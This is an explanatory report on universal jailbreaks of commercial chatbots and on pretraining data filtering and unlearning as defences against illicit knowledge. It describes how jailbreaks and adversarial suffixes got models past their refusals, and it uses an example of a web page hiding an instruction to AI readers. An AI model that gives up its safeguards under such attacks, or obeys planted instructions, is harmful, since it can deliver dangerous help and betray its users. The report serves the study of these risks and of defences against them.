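# Universal jailbreaks of commercial chatbots and the illicit knowledge learned in pretraining

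## What a universal jailbreak is, and the 2025 warning about chatbots

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a chatbot to give an answer its developer trained or configured it to withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain, so its user does not need a new method for each question. Chatbots can answer these questions because developers train them on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the open internet, which includes facts about weapons, drugs, fraud and hacking. Developers then train the chatbots to refuse questions about these topics, but the chatbots retain the information, and a jailbreak can still get them to reveal it.

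### How developers build a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a vast corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to give the actual next token a higher probability. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model must learn some chemistry to predict chemistry text well. The procedure treats a page on a nerve agent the same way as a page on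 aspirin, unless someone removed the nerve agent page beforehand.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Safety training later teaches it to refuse harmful ones, as part of the wider process of turning a base model into an assistant. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), illustrates this process with InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. People wrote ideal answers to sample prompts, and the base model trained on those answers with the same next-token task as before. People also compared different outputs, and a separate reward model learned from the comparisons to predict which outputs they would prefer. Finally, the assistant generated its own answers, and reinforcement learning shifted its weights towards those that the reward model scored highly. If the examples and comparisons favour "I can't help with that"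 as the reply to a request for a weapon recipe, a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request, but not a certain one. NIST warns that attackers can later target these interventions to "recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities".

The public uses AI models through larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system may also include safety classifiers, which are separate detectors that screen inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a reply even when the model has not refused. Someone who reports jailbreaking "ChatGPT" may therefore have bypassed the model's safety training, the classifiers, or both. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its November update, describes every current risk management technique as flawed and recommends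 using several in layers, so that one can work where another fails.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to break the developer's rules about what it may tell them. In the most troublesome form of prompt injection, a third party's text hijacks the model. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening, where the page's owner has hidden a line instructing any AI reader to recommend his brand of compost. An assistant that recommends the compost is following instructions from the page's owner, not the user, but neither the user's request nor the recommendation breaks a safety rule.

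NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and traces it to a basic feature of language models, which receive instructions and data through one channel with no reliable way to tell them apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the models as "inherently confusable". NCSC is most concerned about models that can operate tools. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow, such as sending email or deleting files, whereas a jailbroken chatbot with no tools can only produce text.

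The terminology remains in dispute. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definition of prompt injection, which requires an application to combine its developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input from the user or a third party. He reserves "jailbreaking" for attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he objected when an earlier NIST taxonomy placed jailbreaks under prompt injection. NIST's 2025 edition instead classifies a jailbreak as a kind of "direct prompting attack". As Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, still file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A figure for "prompt injection" that follows either scheme may therefore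 include jailbreaks that involve no third party.

### Two senses of "universal"

A jailbreak method can be universal across questions or across models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the first sense when it compares universal triggers to "master keys" that an attacker can reuse with little adaptation. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) called an attack universal if it works on many questions and transferable, or cross-model, if it works on many models. Their attack was both, but its success varied widely by model. It reached success rates of up to 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude.

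An invented example shows that a jailbreak can be universal or cross-model without being both. Imagine three companies whose chatbots must never reveal how a film ends, and a tester with a list of a hundred films. Through some accident in its training, company A's chatbot stops following the rule whenever a message contains the word "marmalade". The tester gets 97 endings out of it, but the word has no effect on the chatbots of companies B and C, so the method is universal for film endings but not cross-model. Now suppose that all three chatbots will discuss novels, and that four of the hundred films end the same way as the novels they are based on. Asking about the novels is a cross-model method, but it isn't universal because it gets only those four endings from each chatbot.

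Pooling the results hides the difference. The marmalade method succeeds in 32% of all 300 attempts, but so would a trick that worked on about a third of the films with each chatbot. The word "most" also has to be limited to a particular domain, because the 97 endings are no evidence that "marmalade" would get company A's chatbot to break its other rules.

### The Ben-Gurion paper

Universal jailbreaks reached the general press in May 2025 through *Dark LLMs*, a short preprint by Michael Fire, Yitzhak Elbazis, Adi Wasenstein and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. They tried a jailbreak that had been public on Reddit for over seven months on leading large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and found that many were still vulnerable. They then extended the method into what they describe as a more comprehensive universal attack, and report that it got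 past the safeguards of "nearly all" the models they evaluated. After that, the models answered virtually any query and gave their own examples of illegal activities, often with step-by-step instructions.

The term "dark LLM" in the title is a little misleading about the experiment. A dark LLM is a language model built without safeguards, or stripped of them, and used or sold for that reason. The paper's examples include WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers advertise to criminals. But the models the researchers attacked included state-of-the-art commercial systems, and the result concerns how well those systems' safeguards held.

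Fire and colleagues do not describe the attack. *Proceed with Caution*, Ben-Gurion University's account of the work, lists theft, narcotics, insider trading and hacking among the topics on which the jailbreak worked. It attributes jailbreaks in general to a tension between a chatbot's two goals, doing what the user asks and avoiding harmful output. A jailbreak frames the request so that the chatbot puts the first goal ahead of the second.

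Specialists already knew that such attacks existed. Zou and colleagues had published one two years before, and Fire and colleagues credit another team with a universal bypass in April 2025 that worked on a wide range of models. Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in Computerworld's *How 'dark LLMs' produce harmful outputs, despite guardrails* that Fire and colleagues' paper "adds more evidence to what many of us already understand". The more telling finding is probably that a method anybody could have read on Reddit still worked on many leading models more than seven months later.

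The researchers reported the flaw to several leading providers, through bug bounty programmes (schemes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws) and by direct contact, and found the response "underwhelming". They said several companies never answered, and others replied that such flaws fell outside the scope of their programmes and suggested another channel. The university instead says that one major company did not respond and others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. Neither account includes any company's side of the exchange. In *Clear and Present Danger*, a later page from Ben-Gurion University, Rokach acknowledges that awareness has grown over the past year and that some companies now test their systems proactively, though in his view far too little.

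### The five proposals

Fire and colleagues recommend five measures. The first is data curation, which means keeping bomb-making instructions, money-laundering guides and extremist manifestos out of the training corpus, with AI tools to help screen it. The second is "LLM firewalls", software that intercepts prompts and outputs between the user and the model; they name IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard as existing examples. The third is unlearning, which they say holds promise "if perfected" and would change a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge. The fourth is continuous red-teaming, with standing teams authorized to attack their company's own models, published benchmarks of the results, and bounties for outsiders. Under the fifth, public awareness, they also want governments to treat unaligned models as security risks comparable to unlicensed weapons and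 to restrict casual access to them, especially for minors.

Curation comes first because the paper traces the whole vulnerability to the training data. It argues that as long as the data contains dark content, models can learn weaknesses that let users circumvent the safety controls. It offers no experiment to support this, and it seems to confuse why a jailbroken model has harmful knowledge with why the model failed to refuse. Dangerous text in the corpus explains only the knowledge. If company A had removed every plot summary from its corpus, "marmalade" would still switch off the rule about endings, but the chatbot would have no endings to give.

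A difficulty for the proposal comes from Rokach himself, who says in the university's account that newer models can "connect the dots", combining innocuous fragments of knowledge into new harmful content. If he is right, a model trained on a corpus with every bomb manual removed could still work out part of what the manuals contained, and protection would depend more on the firewalls.

### What the authors left out

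Fire and colleagues do not list the models they tested. They give no attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of forbidden questions, that produced a harmful answer) for either the Reddit method or their extension of it. They do not mention a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success, and they report no test of whether the answers were correct or usable.

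Withholding the prompt is easy to defend, but disclosing the number of models tested and how the team scored answers would have helped attackers very little. Without these details, "nearly all" could mean four models out of five or nineteen out of twenty. The reader also cannot tell whether the team attacked the public chatbots or reached the models through programming interfaces, where the filters may differ. Nobody can rerun the test on a later version to see whether a company has fixed the flaw.

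These gaps made it easier for the university's account and press reports to go further than the preprint. The preprint's wording is "nearly all", but Fire says in the university's account that "every model we tested" produced illicit responses. Both could be true if the last few models answered some questions and refused most, but the published evidence does not settle this. The preprint warns that capabilities once limited to states and organised crime "may soon be" available to anyone with a laptop or a phone; in the university's account, the same warning begins with "Today". The Guardian's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Giving Dangerous Responses, Study Finds*, extended the finding from the tested models to "most AI-driven chatbots", as did Tech.co's *Study*. OODA Loop's *It's still easy to trick most AI chatbots into providing harmful information*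 named ChatGPT among the chatbots that the researchers had found easy to fool. The preprint does mention ChatGPT and Gemini as models that have been jailbroken, but it cites other people's work for that.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The warning combines a claim that illicit knowledge is in the models with a claim that anyone can now use it.

A successful jailbreak shows that a model failed to refuse, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the requested knowledge than it seems. The answer may be accurate, or it may be fluent, well organised and wrong. To find out, someone has to ask questions with known answers and have a qualified person mark the replies. Models have surely learned some illicit knowledge, since developers train them on text scraped from the internet, but that doesn't establish how much they learned or how reliable it is. Fire and his colleagues report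 no marking that would support his phrase about the models' "depth of knowledge".

Testing whether people can use the knowledge from a jailbroken chatbot requires a comparison with other sources. Several Slashdot readers objected that such material had been on the internet for years, and one dated it to 1993. They were being flippant, but the objection is serious, because if a search engine helps a novice just as much, the jailbreak has changed little. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other resources such as web search. Measuring it takes volunteers, a safe stand-in for the harmful task, and a control group without the model. The Ben-Gurion experiment had none of these. It does suggest that getting past a refusal can take little skill, since a method copied from Reddit worked on many of the models. It did not test whether an untrained person could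 follow the answer, notice its mistakes and complete the task.

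## How dangerous knowledge enters a model despite data filtering

Most leading AI developers already remove some harmful text before pretraining, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. This follows the Ben-Gurion researchers' recommendation to a small extent. Filtering helps but misses a good deal, partly because even a small error rate can leave many harmful documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions. Much of the dangerous knowledge also appears in textbooks and passing remarks, and a model may be able to infer some of it from harmless facts.

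### From a web page to a training corpus

Suppose a retired microbiologist writes a long blog post on the history of a germ-warfare programme, and one paragraph contains technical detail that an AI developer would rather not teach a model. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the post along with billions of other pages. Other software then strips out the menus and advertisements and keeps the text.

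The developer then removes duplicates. If thirty websites have copied the post word for word, only one copy stays, which saves computing power and makes the model less likely to memorise the exact wording. But deduplication only compares strings of text, so it doesn't remove a magazine article that gives the same detail in different words.

Next, a quality filter discards spam, broken text and pages with little educational value. The microbiologist writes well and knows his subject, so his post passes. Quality filtering may raise the share of hazardous material in a corpus. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. They chose it because models trained on the wider collection did badly on medical tests. A selection that improves a model's medical knowledge probably also teaches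 it more about pathogens and poisons.

Only the harm filter looks specifically for dangerous content, and whatever passes it goes into training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest open experiment described here. The team started with about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens, that had been deduplicated and filtered for quality. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens, half from fresh web pages and most of the rest from academic text. Developers often finish pretraining with a richer mixture of this kind, so a harm filter has to cover scientific papers as well as web pages.

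### How predicting words stores facts

Developers score each next-token prediction by its loss, L = −log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The loss is 6.9 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.001, and 0.7 if that probability was 0.5. Each adjustment of the weights lowers the loss slightly.

In the sentence "Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in 1894", a model that has learned only grammar can predict that the last word will be a place or a year, but it has no basis for favouring 1894 over 1893. It can lower its loss on that word only if its weights come to encode something about Yersin. That information is spread across a great many weights that also serve other predictions, which is one reason developers find it hard to remove a fact later.

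A single adjustment is tiny, and training on other text can undo it. If thousands of pages give the date, they lead to thousands of adjustments in the same direction. Those pages also word the date in various ways, which makes the model more likely to produce it when a user asks in yet another way. The detail in the microbiologist's post may lead to only one adjustment. Models are therefore usually less reliable on rare facts than on common ones.

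Frequency also seems to affect how separately a model represents what it learns. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on artificial sequences. It had only four internal dimensions to represent twelve patterns, so the patterns had to overlap. If vᵢ is the unit vector that represents pattern i, the pattern's entanglement is the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other patterns j. It is 0 when vᵢ is at right angles to every other vector and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. Patterns that were rare in the training data were heavily entangled with others. As the researchers added examples of a rare pattern, its entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of about 0.8. These toy patterns are very different from facts about pathogens, but the result suggests that repetition makes an item more distinct as well as stronger.

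A model can learn from rare material scattered across its training data. GPT-2, a language model that Radford and others trained in 2019 on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. None of the documents was a French lesson, and a filter that removed French documents would have kept nearly all of them.

### Word lists, classifiers and their mistakes

Two measures describe how well a harm filter works. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that it catches, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that really are dangerous:

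recall = dangerous documents flagged ÷ all dangerous documents

precision = dangerous documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged

In a corpus of 100 million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous, a filter with 95% recall would catch 9,500 of the dangerous documents and miss 500. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents (its false-positive rate), the developer would lose 999,900 of them. Such a filter classifies about 99% of all documents correctly, but its precision, the share of discarded documents that are dangerous, is only 9,500 ÷ 1,009,400, or 0.94%.

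The developer can recover most of the harmless documents by having a second, more careful classifier review the flagged million. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it returns all but about 10,000 harmless documents to the corpus. It also returns 475 dangerous ones, which raises the number left in the corpus from 500 to 975.

The filter that takes the least computation is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues compiled theirs from 15,231 scientific papers on topics close to biological weapons. They worked with proxy knowledge, meaning published biology that resembles dangerous biology but is not dangerous itself. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, and the team pruned the list to 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms.

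On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the target documents with a precision of 44%. Its precision on the web would be lower, because more than a third of the test documents were targets, and the proportion on the web is far smaller. The list flagged 8.42% of the web documents, about 35 million. The team could delete all of these or pass them to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a text was to contain the target knowledge. When the team removed only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be targets, it lost 0.94% of the corpus. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

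The two-stage arrangement also takes little computation, because the classifier processes only the 8% of documents that the word list flags. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that all the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored most of them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model that the team trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

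Chen and colleagues next had the small model scan everything and Sonnet check what it flagged. This two-step filter did worse than the small model alone. A model pretrained on the data it filtered even did slightly better on hazardous questions than one pretrained on unfiltered data. They suspect their classifier scores were misleading because they had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A high score on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a filter works until someone trains a model on the filtered data and tests it.

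### What a good filter still leaves behind

Most obviously, dangerous knowledge enters a model through documents that the filter misses. A classifier recognises text like its training examples, and O'Brien and colleagues' examples were almost all scientific papers. They worried that it would overlook the same knowledge in a news article or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms and added the results to the training set. Nobody can be sure that such a list of forms is complete, and an English classifier can't be relied on to catch text in other languages. Rathi and Radford also found that a small increase in errors made an accurate filter markedly less effective when they deliberately corrupted some of its labels.

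Developers may recognise dual-use documents and still want to keep them, because doctors and vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. O'Brien and colleagues' word list includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so it would flag a newspaper article on Covid-19 vaccination that used both terms. Chen and colleagues found that when they set their filter to remove more, the damage was mainly to harmless chemistry and biology. A company that sells its model to hospitals and universities therefore has a strong reason to filter less strictly and keep textbooks in the training data.

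Other dangerous facts appear in documents that are mostly about something else. The microbiologist's post is a long history with one dangerous paragraph, and a filter that classifies whole documents must either keep or delete the entire post. The same detail might appear in a clause of an obituary or a footnote to a court judgment. Deleting every such document would also remove a great deal of harmless text from the training data.

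Finally, a model may infer what the developer removed. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) gives some experimental support, using harmless facts, to Rokach's remark that newer models can "connect the dots". The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with code names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of them to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said what City 50337 was, but the roughly 5,000 statements about it fitted only Paris. Afterwards the model could often name the city and its country and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning or having the statements in its prompt. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias after training on single flips, and defined a mathematical function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs.

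The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions. The test was also easier than the case that worries developers. The model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, using thousands of consistent clues. To work out a laboratory technique from scattered remarks in a filtered corpus, a model would have to construct something that its training data never contained whole. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team gave both, and both models are now old, so current models may well infer more.

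### Models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues tested what filtering achieves by training the same model with and without it. Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology section of WMDP, a public set of questions with four options each, on which guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do much better than guessing without knowing any biology. The team therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the options.

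On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored between 34% and 37%. In a harder version, the model never saw the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this version and the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, about what guessing would give. The difference between the two versions suggests that some of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice test came from skill at taking such tests. Filtering did little harm to performance on general tests, where the average score was 56.1% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it. The lowest average came from the model trained on data from which every document the word list flagged had been deleted.

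In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered the score on WMDP only from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction in harmful capability because the unfiltered model beat guessing, which scores 25%, by only 8.7 points. On the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions, and most or all of it on the harder version. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests at the setting they chose. But they give the size of their model only as "medium", and the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that it had little hazardous knowledge to lose.

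Rathi and Radford tried to solve the problem of the one bad paragraph by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. They then either kept these tokens in the model's input without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. Applied to the microbiologist's post, this would remove the technical passage and leave the history.

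For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less biology knowledge than document filtering did. Token filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects.

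These models still answered questions about medicine. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another gave a coherent but false account of what dry lips might mean. If someone jailbroke a model like this, a judge who didn't know the subject might mistake its answer for a success.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether ignorance makes a model harder to train to refuse, since a model that has never read about a danger could fail to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned the simple distinction between familiar and unfamiliar material. It was much less able to tell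 one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse one forbidden subject but discuss another.

Filtering also withstands retraining better than earlier safeguards, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Those safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.

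In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after tokens were blanked out as after a leading unlearning method was applied. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

These are large improvements on a low starting point. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable text. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only proxies for dangerous material. An attacker who already had a good collection of dangerous documents would face less of an obstacle but would also need the model less.

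All these models are small by commercial standards, and the results may not extend to bigger ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and then the 500 missed documents in the earlier calculation would matter much more than they do for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

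### Why toxic text is a different case

Li and colleagues found that adding toxic text to the training data can make a model's toxicity easier to suppress. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed quantity of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, as 0% to 25% of the corpus. The models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic language. However, their toxicity was easier to suppress because they represented it more distinctly, in line with the toy experiment on entanglement.

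The researchers suppressed toxicity by finding directions in the model's internal activity that separated toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from toxicity while the model was writing. Without this intervention, the model trained on clean text scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 50. A weak push lowered the scores to 36 and 16, respectively. A strong push lowered them to 20 and 3, but also made the second model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan text began to shrink above 10%.

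The team also tried an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. With a strong push, it succeeded on 46% of them against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. Chance could easily produce this difference of 15 requests, so the experiment is much better evidence about toxic language than about jailbreaks.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the case for leaving toxic text in the corpus does not extend to weapons documents, because toxicity is a propensity and technical knowledge is not. A model can be offensive using words it learned from ordinary text, so removing abusive pages does not remove the ability. But it can give the details of a laboratory method only if it has learned them or can infer them, and relatively few documents contain them. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. It also fits their tests of another team's models, which were trained on data filtered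 for toxic and generally harmful content and were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

The distinction suggests that filtering would have mixed results across the wider range of topics in the Ben-Gurion paper. Filtering should work best on specialised knowledge such as virology. It should do less to prevent fraud, because a model can learn most of the facts needed for a convincing lie from business letters and novels.

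### Giving the missing text back

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the summary, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

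The researchers supplied the passages themselves and did not let the models search the live web. Many commercial chatbots now have a search tool, which could fetch similar passages if they are online. In that case, filtering the corpus withholds only the knowledge that a search would not find, unless the developer also controls what the search tool may return.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search using a model could also search without it, so the model adds little. That is fair when the answer is on one readable page. It is less persuasive when the user doesn't know what to search for or can't understand the paper they find, since a model that is good at general biology could help with both.

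A filtered model's reliance on outside text gives its developer some control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford propose offering the public a filtered model and vetted users a full one, and they found that a developer could train the missing material back in at reasonable cost. They also expect a model without the knowledge to need longer written reasoning to compensate, which would give a safety classifier more text to inspect.

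### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements and found that several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned efforts to filter harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it checked the result. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford stated that most leading developers use basic filtering, but they relied on company documents from 2024 and 2025, so their statement doesn't cover what developers have disclosed about models released in 2026.

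Chen and colleagues' study is more informative than a sentence in a model's documentation because it compares methods, including one that failed. But it does not report what share of the corpus the chosen filter removed or name any released Claude model trained on the filtered data, so an outsider cannot use it to judge how much a current Claude model knows about weapons.

Developers could publish more without revealing dangerous facts or helping an attacker, including the share of documents removed, the filter's recall on a sample checked by experts, and the model's score without a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, models and test results but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

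## Why removing knowledge after training is difficult

A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model could filter the training data and start again, but it would pay for pretraining twice. Unlearning, the third of Fire and colleagues' proposals, is meant to be cheaper because it only alters the existing model. The best-known methods mostly make the knowledge harder to reach, and a little further training brings it back. Some newer methods resist retraining much better, but researchers have tested them mainly on very small models.

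### Removed or only hidden

A model may give a wrong or garbled answer about a fact that its weights still encode, because some other change stops it from using the fact. An attacker who reverses that change recovers the fact. If the weights no longer encode the fact, the attacker has to teach it to the model again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose the founders had waited until 1949 and every page in the training data gave that date. Training would have produced slightly different weights. If an unlearning method really removes the date, nobody can tell from the resulting weights which year the pages gave. In symbols,

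I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers have no practical way to calculate it for a large model, so they attack the model and see which facts return.

### How RMU works

Researchers still use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as a baseline. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used to test filtering. The published version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

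RMU needs a forget set, which is text about the unwanted subject, and a retain set, which is text about everything else. For biology, the forget set was the scientific papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For computer security, it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, screened for relevance by a language model. The team left out the WMDP questions themselves because it wanted to remove a whole subject using limited samples of it. It did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because it doubted the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

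The retain set was a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team had also compiled retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set. The model could relearn some of the unwanted material from text too similar to the forget set.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise

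L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_updated(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer of the copy being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the activation at the same layer of the original. The vector u has length 1 and points in a fixed random direction. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, ‖·‖² is squared distance, and α sets how heavily the training penalises changes to the activations on harmless text.

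Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the original model produced (2, 1) for a token in a virology paper. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8) and the forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65. Training lowers the loss by moving the activation towards (6, 8), which is more than four times as long as (2, 1) and unrelated to virology, so later layers can make little use of it. If the same training moves a Wikipedia token's activation from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the retain loss for that token is 1. With the α of 1,200 that the team used for its smallest model, this adds 1,200 to the token's share of the total loss, so training strongly penalizes even small changes to the activations for harmless text.

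Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models, all long since superseded. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would get 25% right on every test. MMLU is a broad test of academic and professional subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
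| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Overall MMLU scores barely changed, but two of the models scored no better than chance on ordinary virology. The retain set was only Wikipedia, which gave RMU little basis for distinguishing dangerous virology from textbook virology.

The team also tried Zou and colleagues' automated attack on Yi-34B, using one biology question and one on computer security. The attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. With RMU applied, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that took part in the work, had claimed on its page *The WMDP Benchmark* that an earlier version of the method removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Two questions are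 very weak evidence for that claim. In the paper, Li, Pan and colleagues are more cautious, conceding that RMU, which changes the weights of only three layers, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they retrained an unlearned model on the computer security forget set, its score recovered.

### What comes back after retraining

That recovery may mean that the knowledge was in the weights all along, or that the retraining taught it again. Deeb and Roger distinguished between these possibilities by retraining the model on some of the "forgotten" facts and testing it on others.

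They used facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they retrained the model on four of them (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't help anyone work out the year of another, so correct answers on the fifth group had to come from information still in the weights. Their measure was the recovery rate:

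recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. The other two were gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

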